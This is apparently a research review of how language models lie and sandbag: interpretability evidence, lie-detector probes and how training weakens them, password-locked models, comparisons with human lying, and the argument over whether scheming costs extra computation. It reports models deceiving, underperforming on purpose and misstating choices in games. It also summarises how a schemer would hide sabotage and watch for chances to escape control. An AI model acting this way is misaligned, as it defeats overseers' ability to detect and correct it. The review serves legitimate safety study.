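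The evidence on lies in longer tasks is more about plans to lie than about false answers. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that, well before the decisive step, AI agents' internal states differ depending on whether the agents will lie or be honest, and that changing those states makes the agents behave more honestly later. An early sign of a coming lie fits both main views, as does an instruction to lie that shows up in an early layer.

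Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, which may change where the pattern appears. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) describes strategic deception in which the model uses its written reasoning to justify the deception as a way to reach a goal. If that reasoning states the truth, perhaps hundreds of tokens before the false reply, the model can read it from its own text, and the layers that produce the final answer need not work it out and reverse it again. A logit lens at the final answer could then show the lie ranked above the truth at every layer, even though the model had worked out the truth earlier.

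No company appears to have published a layer-by-layer reading of this pattern in a frontier model. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, the lens picked up "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a staged blackmail scenario, before the model had written anything. In a model that had learned in training to cheat for reward, the lens picked up "secretly" and "fraud" during ordinary coding tasks. These readings reveal suspicion and hidden intent, but they do not show a correct answer being replaced by a false one.

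### Models trained to give wrong answers

When researchers train a model to state falsehoods, it is often unclear whether the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. It may still represent the sky as blue, it may have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may produce the sentence as a reflex. The team examined seven existing families of deliberately trained models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

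The researchers therefore trained 13 reasoning models, based on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One learned to treat its user as female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a first-person English sentence into French, it used feminine forms. When asked directly, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny it, and then denied it. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 also relied on this belief in 78 percent of new cases, on tasks unlike those in training. The written reasoning gives the truth before the denial, but it may not reflect what the layers do, because the researchers trained the models on such reasoning.

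The detectors did much worse on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears. It fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the probe based on the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a second probe, which reads the model's state as it answers "did you lie?" To find out why, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the gender secret in its prompt. The first probe failed there too, so it may not work on that sort of lie. The second probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training had changed the signal.

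Ying and colleagues found another sign that training moves these signals. Probes trained on four of their types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in base Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. Neither result means that the models no longer represent the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recovered it from the middle layers of models trained to deceive a rival.

Tan and colleagues looked more closely at the order of events. They trained some models to answer science questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, and others to answer wrongly whenever it announced an evaluation. They then found the axis in the residual stream along which deliberately bad runs differ from honest ones, and reset the state's position on it at a single layer:

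$$h \mapsto h + (t^* - h \cdot v)\, v$$

Here $v$ is the unit-length axis, and $t^*$ is the average position of honest runs along it. The reset recovered at least 70 percent of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, including the three that used only a prompt to elicit wrong answers, and the median recovery was 96 percent. It worked only after the early layers had finished recording the intention and before a later layer determined the answer. In one password-trained version of Llama-3-8B, the recording peaked at layer 15, the answer was determined near layer 22, and the reset worked from layer 11 to 19.

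In both prompted and trained models, the intention to lie mostly forms before the answer. The reset left the rest of the state unchanged, so the wrong answer cannot have been settled at that point, though the right one may already have been present.

Further training can also remove the order. Tan and colleagues retrained some password models to push the internal states in a middle band of layers away from their original values. Resetting one layer then recovered almost nothing, with a median of 5 percent or less in each of the three base models. Yet when the researchers fed the stored attention data for the password back into every layer, the models answered as well as before. The models still had the ability, but the intention and the answer now changed together across many layers, so reading the model layer by layer no longer shows a clear sequence. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability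 via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a comparable reorganisation among attention heads, where switching off the heads whose connections change most when a model underperforms on purpose recovers the hidden ability.

### Testing whether a trained model skips the truth

A model prompted to lie has mostly been trained to give correct answers, so it may have to reuse the process that finds them. Training a model to lie changes its weights and rewards only the output. If the model can earn the same reward by producing the false answer directly, the training doesn't favour working out the true one first. For a fixed lie, such as denying any knowledge of the user's gender, the model can simply memorise the denial. The models that Mallen and colleagues trained could satisfy one of "Bob's" rules just by looking for negation words.

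Some of Tan and colleagues' models seem to have used an even simpler strategy. In at least one retrained password run, the model gave the same letter to every question when the password was missing. If the correct letters are evenly spread, this is right 25 percent of the time. The researchers accepted a trained model if its accuracy with and without the password differed by at least 20 points, so a model that always answered "A" without the password could easily qualify. Its wrong answers would still count as lies under the working definition, because it answers correctly with the password, but it could give them without working out the correct answers.

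Accuracy on new questions is therefore a good first check. With four options, a model that ignores the truth should be right about a quarter of the time. As with true/false questions, accuracy far below chance shows that the model uses the correct answer, but not whether that answer was ever the model's leading candidate.

Tan and colleagues' data could help with that. They judged when an answer had settled by checking whether internal states that lead to the same output letter are closer together than states that lead to different ones. When the model lies, the output letter is wrong. Grouping the states by the correct letter instead would show whether they first cluster by that letter and only later by the wrong one. If they never cluster by the correct letter, the model has probably skipped the truth step, or holds the truth in a form this measure misses.

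Clusters around the correct letter could also be a by-product, so the researcher would have to remove that information to test whether the model uses it. Campbell and colleagues erased the truth signal from a few layers at a time in Llama-2-70B-chat, and the same could be done to a trained liar before its answer settles. Suppose the liar is right on 2 percent of new four-option questions. If it needs the truth in order to avoid it, its accuracy should rise towards 25 percent, because it can no longer tell which option to avoid, but if it has learned to produce a wrong answer directly, its accuracy should stay near 2 percent. Repeating the test on the untrained model with an instruction to lie would show whether training had changed how the model reaches a wrong answer.

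## How far the comparison with human lying holds

A model trained to lie may learn to produce a false answer without working out the true one. The usual account in psychology is that people mostly cannot do this, because a question automatically brings the true answer to mind and a liar has to hold it back. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes a version in which hearing the question activates the truth in long-term memory. The person then decides to lie, inhibits the truthful answer and constructs a plausible false one, often by changing the truth slightly.

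Psychologists call the competition between the two answers response conflict, and they use it to explain why lying is slow. In a meta-analysis of 114 studies with 3,307 participants, people took longer to lie than to tell the truth. The conflict can also show in how people move. In one experiment, participants answered yes/no questions about their own lives by moving a game controller towards a corner of a large screen. When they lied, their arms first drifted towards the true answer.

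### Whether the truth helps a person to lie

*Lying relies on the truth* (Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere, 2014) proposes that the truth helps liars as well as hindering them. On its two-step account, a person retrieves the truth and then derives the lie from it. Self-reports from an earlier study support this. In that study, 76 percent of participants said they lied on yes/no questions by giving the opposite of the truth, and 70 percent said the truth helped them think of a lie on open questions. But people can be wrong about how they think, so Debey and colleagues measured reaction times.

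In the first experiment, 26 students at Ghent University answered questions such as "Are you a student?" by pressing a "yes" or "no" key. The colour of the key word showed whether they should lie. Above and below that word, the screen showed "YES", "NO" or a row of hash signs, which the students had to ignore.

A student who has to lie about being a student must press "no". If the truth only competes with the lie, seeing "YES" should strengthen the truth and make lying harder, while seeing "NO" should make lying easier because it names the right key. If the student needs to retrieve the truth before lying, "YES" should make lying easier and "NO" should make it harder.

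| | True answer shown | False answer shown | Hash signs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when lying | 11.2% | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| Response time when lying | 1,289 ms | 1,311 ms | 1,263 ms |
| Errors when truthful | 8.1% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| Response time when truthful | 1,094 ms | 1,145 ms | 1,078 ms |

The students lied faster and more accurately when they saw the true answer than when they saw the false one, which is hard to explain if the truth only interferes with lying. But they were just 22 milliseconds faster, and they lied fastest when they saw the hash signs, so the true answer sped up lying only compared with the false one. Debey and colleagues reply that hash signs are a poor baseline because they are neither words nor possible answers and may be easier to ignore.

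The second experiment, with 49 students in the analysis, varied how often the distracting word was the true answer. In the group that saw the true answer on 75 percent of trials, lies were 71 milliseconds faster with the true answer on screen than with the false one. In the group that saw it on 25 percent, the difference was 11 milliseconds, which could be chance, although lies were still 3.5 percentage points more accurate with the true answer. Debey and colleagues take the larger effect as support, since distracting words also have more influence in other tasks when they usually help. But students who noticed that the word was usually true could have read the true answer from the screen. That would show that people can build a lie from a truth in front of them, but not that they normally lie this way.

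Later experiments also found that showing people the true answer helps them lie (Foerster, Pfister and colleagues, 2022, *Post-execution monitoring in dishonesty*). The strongest challenge comes from the same team at the University of Würzburg, in a study described by Fradera (2018) in *Cognitive approach to lie detection rendered useless by made-up alibi*. In that study, 36 participants secretly drew shapes on a sheet of paper, tore it up and hid the pieces, then had to claim that they had emailed a file instead. They answered faster and more accurately when they followed this alibi than when they told the truth. In a further experiment, the team added distracting words like those of Debey and colleagues. The true answer helped with everyday questions but made no difference to questions covered by the alibi.

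Practice also affects how hard it is to lie. In *The ease of lying* (2011), people who lied often during the test found lying easier, and people who mostly told the truth found it harder. So the truth does not always come to mind as strongly, and people may be able to tell a prepared lie without thinking of the truth first.

### Answers that settle in later layers

In *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024) looked for a similar difficulty in language models. They examined how the model's prediction develops from layer to layer. They could not use response time because a forward pass takes the same number of operations whether the answer is true or false.

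Their main results come from Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters. The model completed statements, sometimes with an instruction to tell the truth and sometimes with an instruction to lie, and the researchers kept only statements on which it did both successfully. They applied the logit lens at the token just before the answer. From the probability $p_l(v)$ of each token $v$ at layer $l$, they computed two quantities:

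$$H_l = -\sum_v p_l(v)\log p_l(v), \qquad D_l = \sum_v p_{\text{final}}(v)\log\frac{p_{\text{final}}(v)}{p_l(v)}$$

$H_l$ is the entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. $D_l$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the layer's prediction is from the model's final one.

When the model told the truth, the probability of its eventual answer rose in earlier layers and ended higher than when it lied. Entropy was lower from the middle layers on, and the divergence fell earlier and faster. Results were similar in two Llama chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and also with a tuned lens and with other wordings of the instruction. The researchers described the curves but did not test them statistically.

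Dombrowski and Corlouer think most of the effect may arise simply because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. If an honest model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33. If a lying model divides its probability evenly among Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and Brisbane, the entropy is 1.39, even if "Canberra" was not a candidate at any layer. Higher entropy is therefore not a sign that the truth is competing with the lie.

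Huan and colleagues report that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lied about Australia's capital, entropy was about 2 at the question mark, where "Canberra" was the top candidate. Two tokens later, entropy was about 6 and the candidates included New York, Sydney and Perth. The increase may reflect only that the model had several lies available by then.

Having more lies to choose from also seems to slow people down. In the *Telling Lies* experiments, lying added more time for people who had two or three possible lies than for people who had one. Part of the extra time people take to lie therefore comes from choosing a lie, and it would remain even if the truth were easy to suppress. Dombrowski and Corlouer suggest repeating their test on questions with only two answers, which would leave one possible lie for each honest answer.

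The finding that lies settle later is also ambiguous, because $D_l$ measures the distance to the final answer, not to the correct one. It would stay high for longer if the middle layers favoured "Canberra" and later layers replaced it. But it would also stay high if the middle layers spread their probability over many cities before settling on one, which could happen in redirected retrieval. Plotting the probability of the correct answer in the lying runs would distinguish these cases, if the lens can decode that answer in the middle layers.

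One result looks more like response conflict. The difference between lies and honest answers was much smaller on statements adapted from FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions that the model more often got wrong when it tried to be truthful. If the model knows a fact less well, the truth should compete less with the lie. Something similar seems to happen in people. Debey and colleagues cite a study in which lying delayed answers more for recent events, which are easier to remember, than for older ones.

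A model that is unsure of a fact will probably also settle on the honest answer in a later layer. That would narrow the gap between honest answers and lies even if lies were no easier. The results would support response conflict only if lies about poorly known facts settled in earlier layers than lies about well-known ones. Comparing the lying runs with each other would test this.

### What the Rift score measures

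Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, reports a number that is higher when a model lies about something it knows than when it answers honestly. Nyoma calls it a conflict signature. To compute it, Nyoma stacks the vectors of all the tokens at one layer into a matrix and finds its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The score, called residual rank, is the share that falls outside the eight largest:

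$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \dots}$$

Nyoma measured the share of the total outside the eight main directions and averaged it over the layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average was 16.0 percent for honest answers and 22.7 percent for lies.

The formula measures how varied the tokens' vectors are, and has no term for truth or for competition between two answers. Many things can make the vectors more varied, including a longer or more elaborate prompt, so how strongly the score indicates conflict depends on how well the controls rule out those other causes.

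The most original control tests whether the score just detects wrong answers. Nyoma trained small GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and then to answer wrongly. Other models, called naive liars, learned only the wrong answers, so they should have no truth to conflict with. In the smaller, 117-million-parameter version, the score was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. A wrong answer alone evidently does not raise the score. But only the triggered lies had the trigger in their prompt, and the trigger might raise the score by itself. A model trained to answer correctly both with and without the trigger would show how much of the difference the trigger explains.

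Nyoma then tested three chat models without further training: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Nyoma used a role-play instruction saying that, within a story, the usual answer was wrong. For each model, Nyoma kept only the facts it got right when asked plainly and wrong in the story, which left 18, 40 and 34 facts respectively. The lie scored higher than the correct answer on all of them.

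This is the basis for the claim that the score can identify a lie without labels. The procedure takes two runs on the same question and picks the one with the higher score as the lie. It needs no examples marked true or false, but each pair must contain exactly one lie.

All the lies came from the role-play instruction and all the honest answers from plain questions, so the 92 results across the three models may reflect the same difference between two prompts, repeated for each fact. This is a bigger problem than the small samples, since guessing would get 18 out of 18 right only about once in 260,000 attempts.

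Nyoma tested whether lies scored higher because their prompts were longer by adding the word "Note:" to the honest prompts until they were the same length. On 20 geography facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the honest score from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies. But the score measures variety, and repeating one word makes a prompt longer without making it much more varied. An equally long story in which the character tells the truth would be a fairer comparison.

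Another of Nyoma's experiments comes closer to human lying. The model played a game in which it had to invent a lie and make the user believe it. In the control, it had to help a teammate, with a prompt of nearly the same length. The score was higher for the lie than for the control on all 24 facts that Qwen2.5-7B lied about and all 11 that Phi-3-mini lied about. This is better evidence that the score is related to deceiving someone, although the two prompts still describe different tasks.

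The score also depends on whether the model knows the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 0.198 for honest answers, 0.227 for answers the model made up because it did not know the fact, and 0.279 for lies. In Phi-3-mini, the scores for made-up answers and lies did not overlap, but Nyoma found that in the smallest Qwen model the score may not distinguish lying from uncertainty unless it is calculated by comparing two runs on the same question.

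Nyoma's more direct attempts to find a suppressed truth mostly failed. In GPT-2 models, the logit lens recovered the correct answer from the middle layers in only 5 to 15 percent of cases, possibly because the lens reads those models poorly. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Nyoma subtracted the average difference between lying and honest states from lying runs on eight facts, but the model never switched to the correct answer. Adding the difference to honest runs never produced a plausible lie. By contrast, patching has turned many lies into correct answers in Llama models.

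One GPT-2 result resembles response conflict more closely than residual rank does. Nyoma counted how many different tokens ranked first across the upper layers and found more in triggered lies than in honest answers or the naive liar's answers. This suggests that more candidates were competing, but the correct answer may not have been among them.

### Automatic truths, ingredients and delays

There is some evidence that the truth appears automatically in both people and language models. People's arms drift towards the true answer when they lie, and "Canberra" is the leading answer inside the model at the question mark, even though the prompt has already told the model to lie. The drift shows that the truth influences a person's lie as they produce it, but finding "Canberra" inside the model does not establish that it has any effect on the model's lie.

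The alibi experiments suggest a closer parallel. An alibi gives a person a false answer in advance, as a user gives a model one by naming a wrong option. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a named option redirected the model's search for an answer, while asking "Are you sure?" seemed to make it suppress the correct one. People with and without an alibi differ in much the same way. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the people knew their alibi was false, whereas a sycophantic model may be treating the user's answer as true. A better test would be to instruct a model to lie about the same questions with and without a false answer in the prompt.

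Whether a liar needs the truth to produce the lie depends on the question. To lie reliably in answer to yes/no questions, people must use the right answer in some way, as models must. The experiments by Debey and colleagues mainly provide evidence about the order of the steps, suggesting that people retrieve the truth before they choose the lie. Debey and colleagues caution that the two steps may overlap, that they did not test open questions, and that people might tell a well-practised lie without retrieving the truth at all. They also expect the truth to compete with the lie once the person has built it, so in people the truth may both help and hinder lying.

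The closest evidence for models comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, whose answers changed when the truth signal was erased from some of its layers, though that signal may have represented the answer the model planned to give. The distractor experiment could be repeated on a model with few changes, by placing an irrelevant "yes" or "no" beside the question and measuring the probability of the lie. Models tend to copy words from their prompts, so seeing the false answer should normally make the lie more likely. If seeing the true answer raised that probability more, it would be good evidence that the model builds the lie from the truth.

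The comparison is weakest on response time. In the first experiment by Debey and colleagues, people took 166 to 195 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth, depending on the distractor. Foerster and colleagues found that people were also slower on an unrelated task immediately after a lie, probably because they were still monitoring what they had just said. A model whose answer settles in a later layer takes no longer, because it runs every layer anyway. However, models that reason in writing before they reply can take longer. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) propose the length of that reasoning as a counterpart to human reaction time in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*.

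## What it costs a model to reverse the truth

A forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". The overhead of a lie, meaning the computation it needs beyond what the true answer needs, therefore cannot appear as extra arithmetic within one pass.

The cost can still appear in other ways. A reversal takes up layers, which leaves fewer for later computation, and it occupies attention heads that could be doing something else. It can also fail, in which case the model gives the true answer. A model that reasons in writing may write more before it lies, and each extra token requires another full forward pass.

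### Layers and attention heads

A model that builds its lie from the truth must compute the truth before it can reverse it. In Llama-2-70B-chat, the sign change that Campbell and colleagues found takes five of the 80 layers. It ends some 16 layers before the model starts to write out its answer, so a five-layer delay should not affect that answer.

The delay would matter if the model worked out the truth only in its last few layers. If the same model needed 77 layers to find the honest answer to a hard question, only three would remain, too few for a reversal that takes five. The model could then answer the question honestly but could not lie about it. Smaller models have less room, since five layers would be 16 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's 32.

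There is some evidence that models need more layers to judge harder statements. Long and colleagues found that their probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were most accurate at about layer 14 on simple statements, but at layer 16 on compound statements and on claims from more varied collections. Even layer 16 leaves half the network in which to reverse the truth. These results are weak evidence about when the model works out the truth, because in the lying runs the probes may be reading the planned lie.

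Redirected retrieval would need no extra layers, because the model would look up "Sydney" in the layers where it would otherwise have looked up "Canberra". To test whether lying works this way or by reversing a finished answer, a researcher could collect questions that a model answers correctly but settles only in its last few layers, and then tell it to lie about them. These lies should fail more often than lies about easy facts if the model has to reverse a finished answer, but not if the instruction redirects the search. The test would need questions with only two possible answers, since lies tend to settle later when there are many to choose from.

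Few attention heads are involved, only 46 of 5,120 (0.9 percent) in Llama-2-70B-chat. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of 1,024 (1.2 percent).

These percentages are a poor measure of cost. They omit some of the computation that lying depends on. Lying in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also depends on the blocks that process each template token separately, and patching the 46 heads in the larger model did not fully restore its accuracy to the honest level. The percentages also count heads that run whether or not the model lies, so the true cost is the other work those heads would have done. Lying seems to use capacity that would otherwise be idle, although Huan and colleagues describe the model as stealing computation at the template tokens. The model has to process those tokens anyway, and its honest answers barely depend on what happens there. Huan and colleagues also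 report that their interventions against lying left the model's scores on standard benchmarks intact, which suggests that the parts they changed do little else that those benchmarks measure.

Psychologists estimate how much attention a task takes by having people do a second task at the same time. The same method could work on a model, which would answer a question while keeping track of an unrelated list, once honestly and once with a lie. If reversing the truth uses capacity that the model also needs for the list, it should remember the list less well when it lies.

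### How often the reversal fails

A model that lied perfectly would answer wrongly whenever its judgement was correct and, by accident, correctly whenever its judgement was mistaken. A model that scores 97 percent when honest should therefore score 3 percent when it lies. If it scores higher, some of its lies have failed.

Long and colleagues measured both scores on several kinds of statement. The table applies this reasoning to their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The shortfall is $d - (100 - a)$, where $a$ is the honest accuracy and $d$ is the accuracy under the instruction to deceive, both in percent.

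| Statements | Honest accuracy | Perfect liar | Actual accuracy when told to lie | Shortfall | Failed lies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97.14 | 2.86 | 10.25 | 7.39 | 8% |
| Two statements joined by "and" | 95.41 | 4.59 | 24.71 | 20.12 | 22% |
| Negated | 92.86 | 7.14 | 32.37 | 25.23 | 29% |
| Comparisons of numbers | 91.99 | 8.01 | 30.76 | 22.75 | 27% |
| Factual recall (CounterFact) | 75.92 | 24.08 | 36.34 | 12.26 | 24% |
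| Varied claims (CommonClaim) | 77.03 | 22.97 | 29.71 | 6.74 | 12% |

The last column corrects for statements the model gets wrong even when answering honestly. It assumes that the model ignores the instruction to lie on some fraction $f$ of the statements and gives its honest answer, and that it gives the opposite answer on the rest. The shortfall then equals $f(2a - 100)$, so for simple statements $f$ is 7.39 / 94.28, or about 8 percent. If the model instead guessed at random on those statements, $f$ would be twice as large.

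The lying scores almost certainly compare the model's outputs with the truth, as the calculation above assumes, but the caption to the original table is ambiguous. It first describes that comparison, then defines accuracy in the deceptive condition as a probe's success in predicting the false word that the model was told to give. Under the second definition, 10.25 percent would mean that the probe nearly always failed, although the same probes reached about 80 percent in the middle layers. The text also cites the table as evidence that models systematically reverse their answers, which would be odd if the scores measured the probe's success. Other experiments have also found that this model lies readily.

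On that reading, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fails to lie nearly three times as often on "and" statements as on simple ones. It judges both about equally well when answering honestly, so the lying itself seems to be harder on "and" statements.

One possible reason is that the model reverses each claim in a statement instead of the statement as a whole. A statement that joins a true claim to a false one is false, so a liar should answer "True". But reversing both claims still leaves one true and one false, so a model that did this would answer "False", which is correct. In this dataset each claim is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so about 41 percent of the statements mix a true claim with a false one. A model that always reversed each claim would score about 41 percent when told to lie, and a model that always reversed the whole statement would score under 5 percent. The actual score,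 24.71 percent, lies between them.

Checking which lies failed would test this explanation. If the failures cluster in the mixed statements, the instruction acts on each fact before the model has an overall answer, which is closer to redirected retrieval than to a late reversal. If they are spread evenly, the model is less reliable on longer statements.

The other models in the same table make it hard to conclude that difficulty is the cause. Gemma-2-9B resembles Llama-3.1-8B, with a shortfall of 14 points on simple statements and 30 on "and" statements. In the remaining five models, the shortfall was smaller on "and" statements. Most of these models seldom lied even on simple statements. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was right on 99.47 percent of simple statements when honest and 60.17 percent when told to deceive, a shortfall of almost 60 points.

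The larger model presumably has more than enough capacity to reverse a true/false judgement, since the smaller model does so nine times in ten. It may have resisted the instruction because it was trained to be honest, or it may have read the prompt differently. A low accuracy score could therefore reflect difficulty reversing the answer, unwillingness to do so, or both. The honest swapped-label task would help separate them, because a model that finds reversal hard should also fail at that task, while one that is only reluctant to deceive should do it well.

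### Longer reasoning before a lie

In models that reason in writing, a lie can cost more arithmetic in the ordinary sense.

Morales and colleagues tested three models: Google's Gemma-4-e4b, Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered 210 four-option multiple-choice questions, up to 20 times each. Some questions required applying a stated rule to a case, some were about what most people think, and others were about what someone ought to do. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the model to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for the truth. They expected the bullshitter role to take the least effort, because a speaker indifferent to the truth doesn't need to work it out.

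The models mostly followed instructions in the first two roles, choosing the correct answer at least 99.9 percent of the time as truth-tellers and a wrong one 96 to 98 percent of the time as liars. Morales and colleagues excluded the answers that broke the instruction and compared the length of the reasoning in the rest, using geometric means, which give less weight to a few very long traces.

| Model | Fewer tokens when truthful than when lying | Tokens per lie, relative to truth | Tokens when indifferent, relative to truth | Correct answers when indifferent |
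|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% | 2.0 times | 2.1 times | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% | 3.1 times | 4.0 times | 41.2% |

Gemma's small difference understates the effect because it covers only answers that came with reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28.4 percent of its truthful runs but only 5.8 percent of its lying runs.

Some traces look like truth-then-override written out. In one, GPT-OSS worked out that option D was correct, ruled it out because a liar must say something false, noted that any of the other three would work, and chose A. In others, the models ranked the wrong answers by how convincing they sounded, or checked at the end that their choice was false. Morales and colleagues presented these as examples and did not count how often each kind of step occurred.

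Results from the indifferent role are the main reason to doubt that the models wrote extra tokens because they were reversing the truth. Gemma and GPT-OSS used about as many tokens in that role as they did when lying, and Qwen used 29 percent more. GPT-OSS is the strongest evidence, because three quarters of its indifferent answers were correct and it still wrote twice as much as it did as a truth-teller. A model can evidently write a long trace before a true answer if its role is strange enough.

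The traces fit this explanation. They include attempts to work out what a bullshitter would do, and some describe the prompt as a possible test of whether the model would break its rules. The instructions also conflicted, because every question came with an instruction to think carefully, while the role was not to care about the truth. The truth-teller role needs no such interpretation because it requires only what a chat model normally does. A fairer control would be an honest role with an equally unusual rule, such as working out the correct answer and giving the letter after the correct one.

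Even without these problems, the length of the reasoning would be an imperfect measure of the computation behind an answer, because models often keep writing after the answer is settled. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes trained to predict a reasoning model's final answer while the model was still writing. On easier questions that mostly needed recall, the probes could often identify the answer from the start. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as a probe was 95 percent confident saved 68 percent of its tokens on those questions, with a small loss of accuracy, and 33 percent on a harder set of science questions, with no loss.

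GPT-OSS-120B, which Morales and colleagues also tested, could do without 61 percent of its tokens on the easier questions. As an invented example, suppose it writes 100 tokens before a true answer and 200 before a lie, and has settled on its answer by the 40th token in both cases. The lie would then have taken no extra work, because the additional 100 tokens came after the model had settled on its answer. If it settled on the lie only at the 140th token, the lie would have taken extra work. Running Goodfire's probes on lying traces would show which case is closer to what happens.

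There is also evidence that more reasoning makes deception less likely, which complicates the use of long traces as a sign of lying. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by telling a manager that a colleague did the work you are being praised for. The models had to recommend an honest or a deceptive option, either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

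The content of the reasoning did not fully explain the choice. Another model read reasoning traces from Gemma-3-27B, cut off before they revealed the decision, and tried to predict it. It correctly predicted about 97 percent of honest recommendations but only about 53 percent of deceptive ones, no better than chance. Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the internal states also reversed deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones.

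Yuan and colleagues studied whether a model chooses to deceive, while Morales and colleagues studied how a model deceives when the prompt instructs it to. Recommending silence also doesn't count as a lie under the working definition. Both results could hold if, as Morales and colleagues suggest, honesty is the models' stable default and they need extra reasoning to keep following an instruction that goes against it.

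Unprompted lies would test that idea better. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 models play simple two-player games. The model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it, and then the other player chose. All 18 misstated their choice in some conditions, generally more often when doing so could win them points. Models that did better on reasoning tests tended to misstate their choice more often.

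According to Morales and colleagues, a later analysis by Taylor and Bergen of four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, found longer reasoning on the trials in which a model misstated its choice. Lying seems to take extra reasoning here, even though the models had no role to interpret. But the longer reasoning could also lead to the lying, since a model that happens to think longer about the payoffs is more likely to notice that a false message would increase its own.

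### The argument that scheming is too slow

Some of the interest in how much extra computation lying takes comes from concern about more capable systems than these. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether an AI might hide its real goals from its overseers and perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming and puts its probability at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than humans and trained by standard methods. One reason for hope is that scheming takes more thinking than honesty, so training might favour honest models for their speed.

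The argument's premise is that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip, and Carlsmith describes three kinds. The schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal. It must keep checking whether it could now escape control, without falling for opportunities that its overseers have faked to catch it. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it must hide the sabotage by inventing excuses and keeping its story consistent under scrutiny.

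Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, illustrates the first kind with a model that wants gold coins. That goal alone does not tell the model what to do in training, so it must reason that pleasing its trainers now will bring more coins later. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an essay that grew out of conversations with Hubinger, adds that a model that stores only its simple goal would have to repeat this reasoning in every training episode.

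The extra reasoning must also use up computation that the model could have spent on its task. Carlsmith gives a rough estimate for a hypothetical network with 1,000 layers that can do fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses about 0.1 percent of them. He notes that the estimate could be too high, because a model might do this reasoning in parallel with its task or remember the conclusion from an earlier episode.

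Training must then select against the extra computation. It could do so directly, if the schemer scores worse because it has less computation left, or through a general preference for faster solutions. Hubinger is sceptical of relying on such a preference. A network's size sets a hard limit on how long it can compute, and below that limit training does not penalize extra steps. Developers could make the limit tighter, but they keep building larger models because those perform better. In one set of experiments, networks just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data, which Hubinger takes as evidence that selecting for speed gives poor models. The essay responds that developers could start with very little computing time and add more only until the model does its task well, a point that an honest model would reach first.

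Finally, the extra computation that scheming requires must outweigh the advantage of a simpler goal. Almost any long-term goal will lead a schemer to perform well, so training can give it a very simple one, whereas an honest model needs the specific goal that training rewards. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001 percent of a large model's parameters, compared with 0.1 percent of its computation for the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Nobody knows how much each matters in training, so the thousandfold difference is only suggestive. Carlsmith thinks the slowdown probably matters more, but that both effects could easily be lost among other influences, such as how much room developers give a model to write out its reasoning. Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower but still expects training to favour them.

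The experiments on lying test only a small part of the premise that deception needs extra computation. They measure the computation a model uses to carry out a lie that the prompt has ordered. On Carlsmith's account, scheming is computationally demanding because the model must also decide whether, when and to whom to lie, keep its story consistent, and watch for detection. The models in these experiments don't need to do any of this, because the prompt specifies the lie, the answer is usually one word long, and nobody is checking. We can therefore learn almost nothing about those tasks from the computation needed to reverse "True" to "False".

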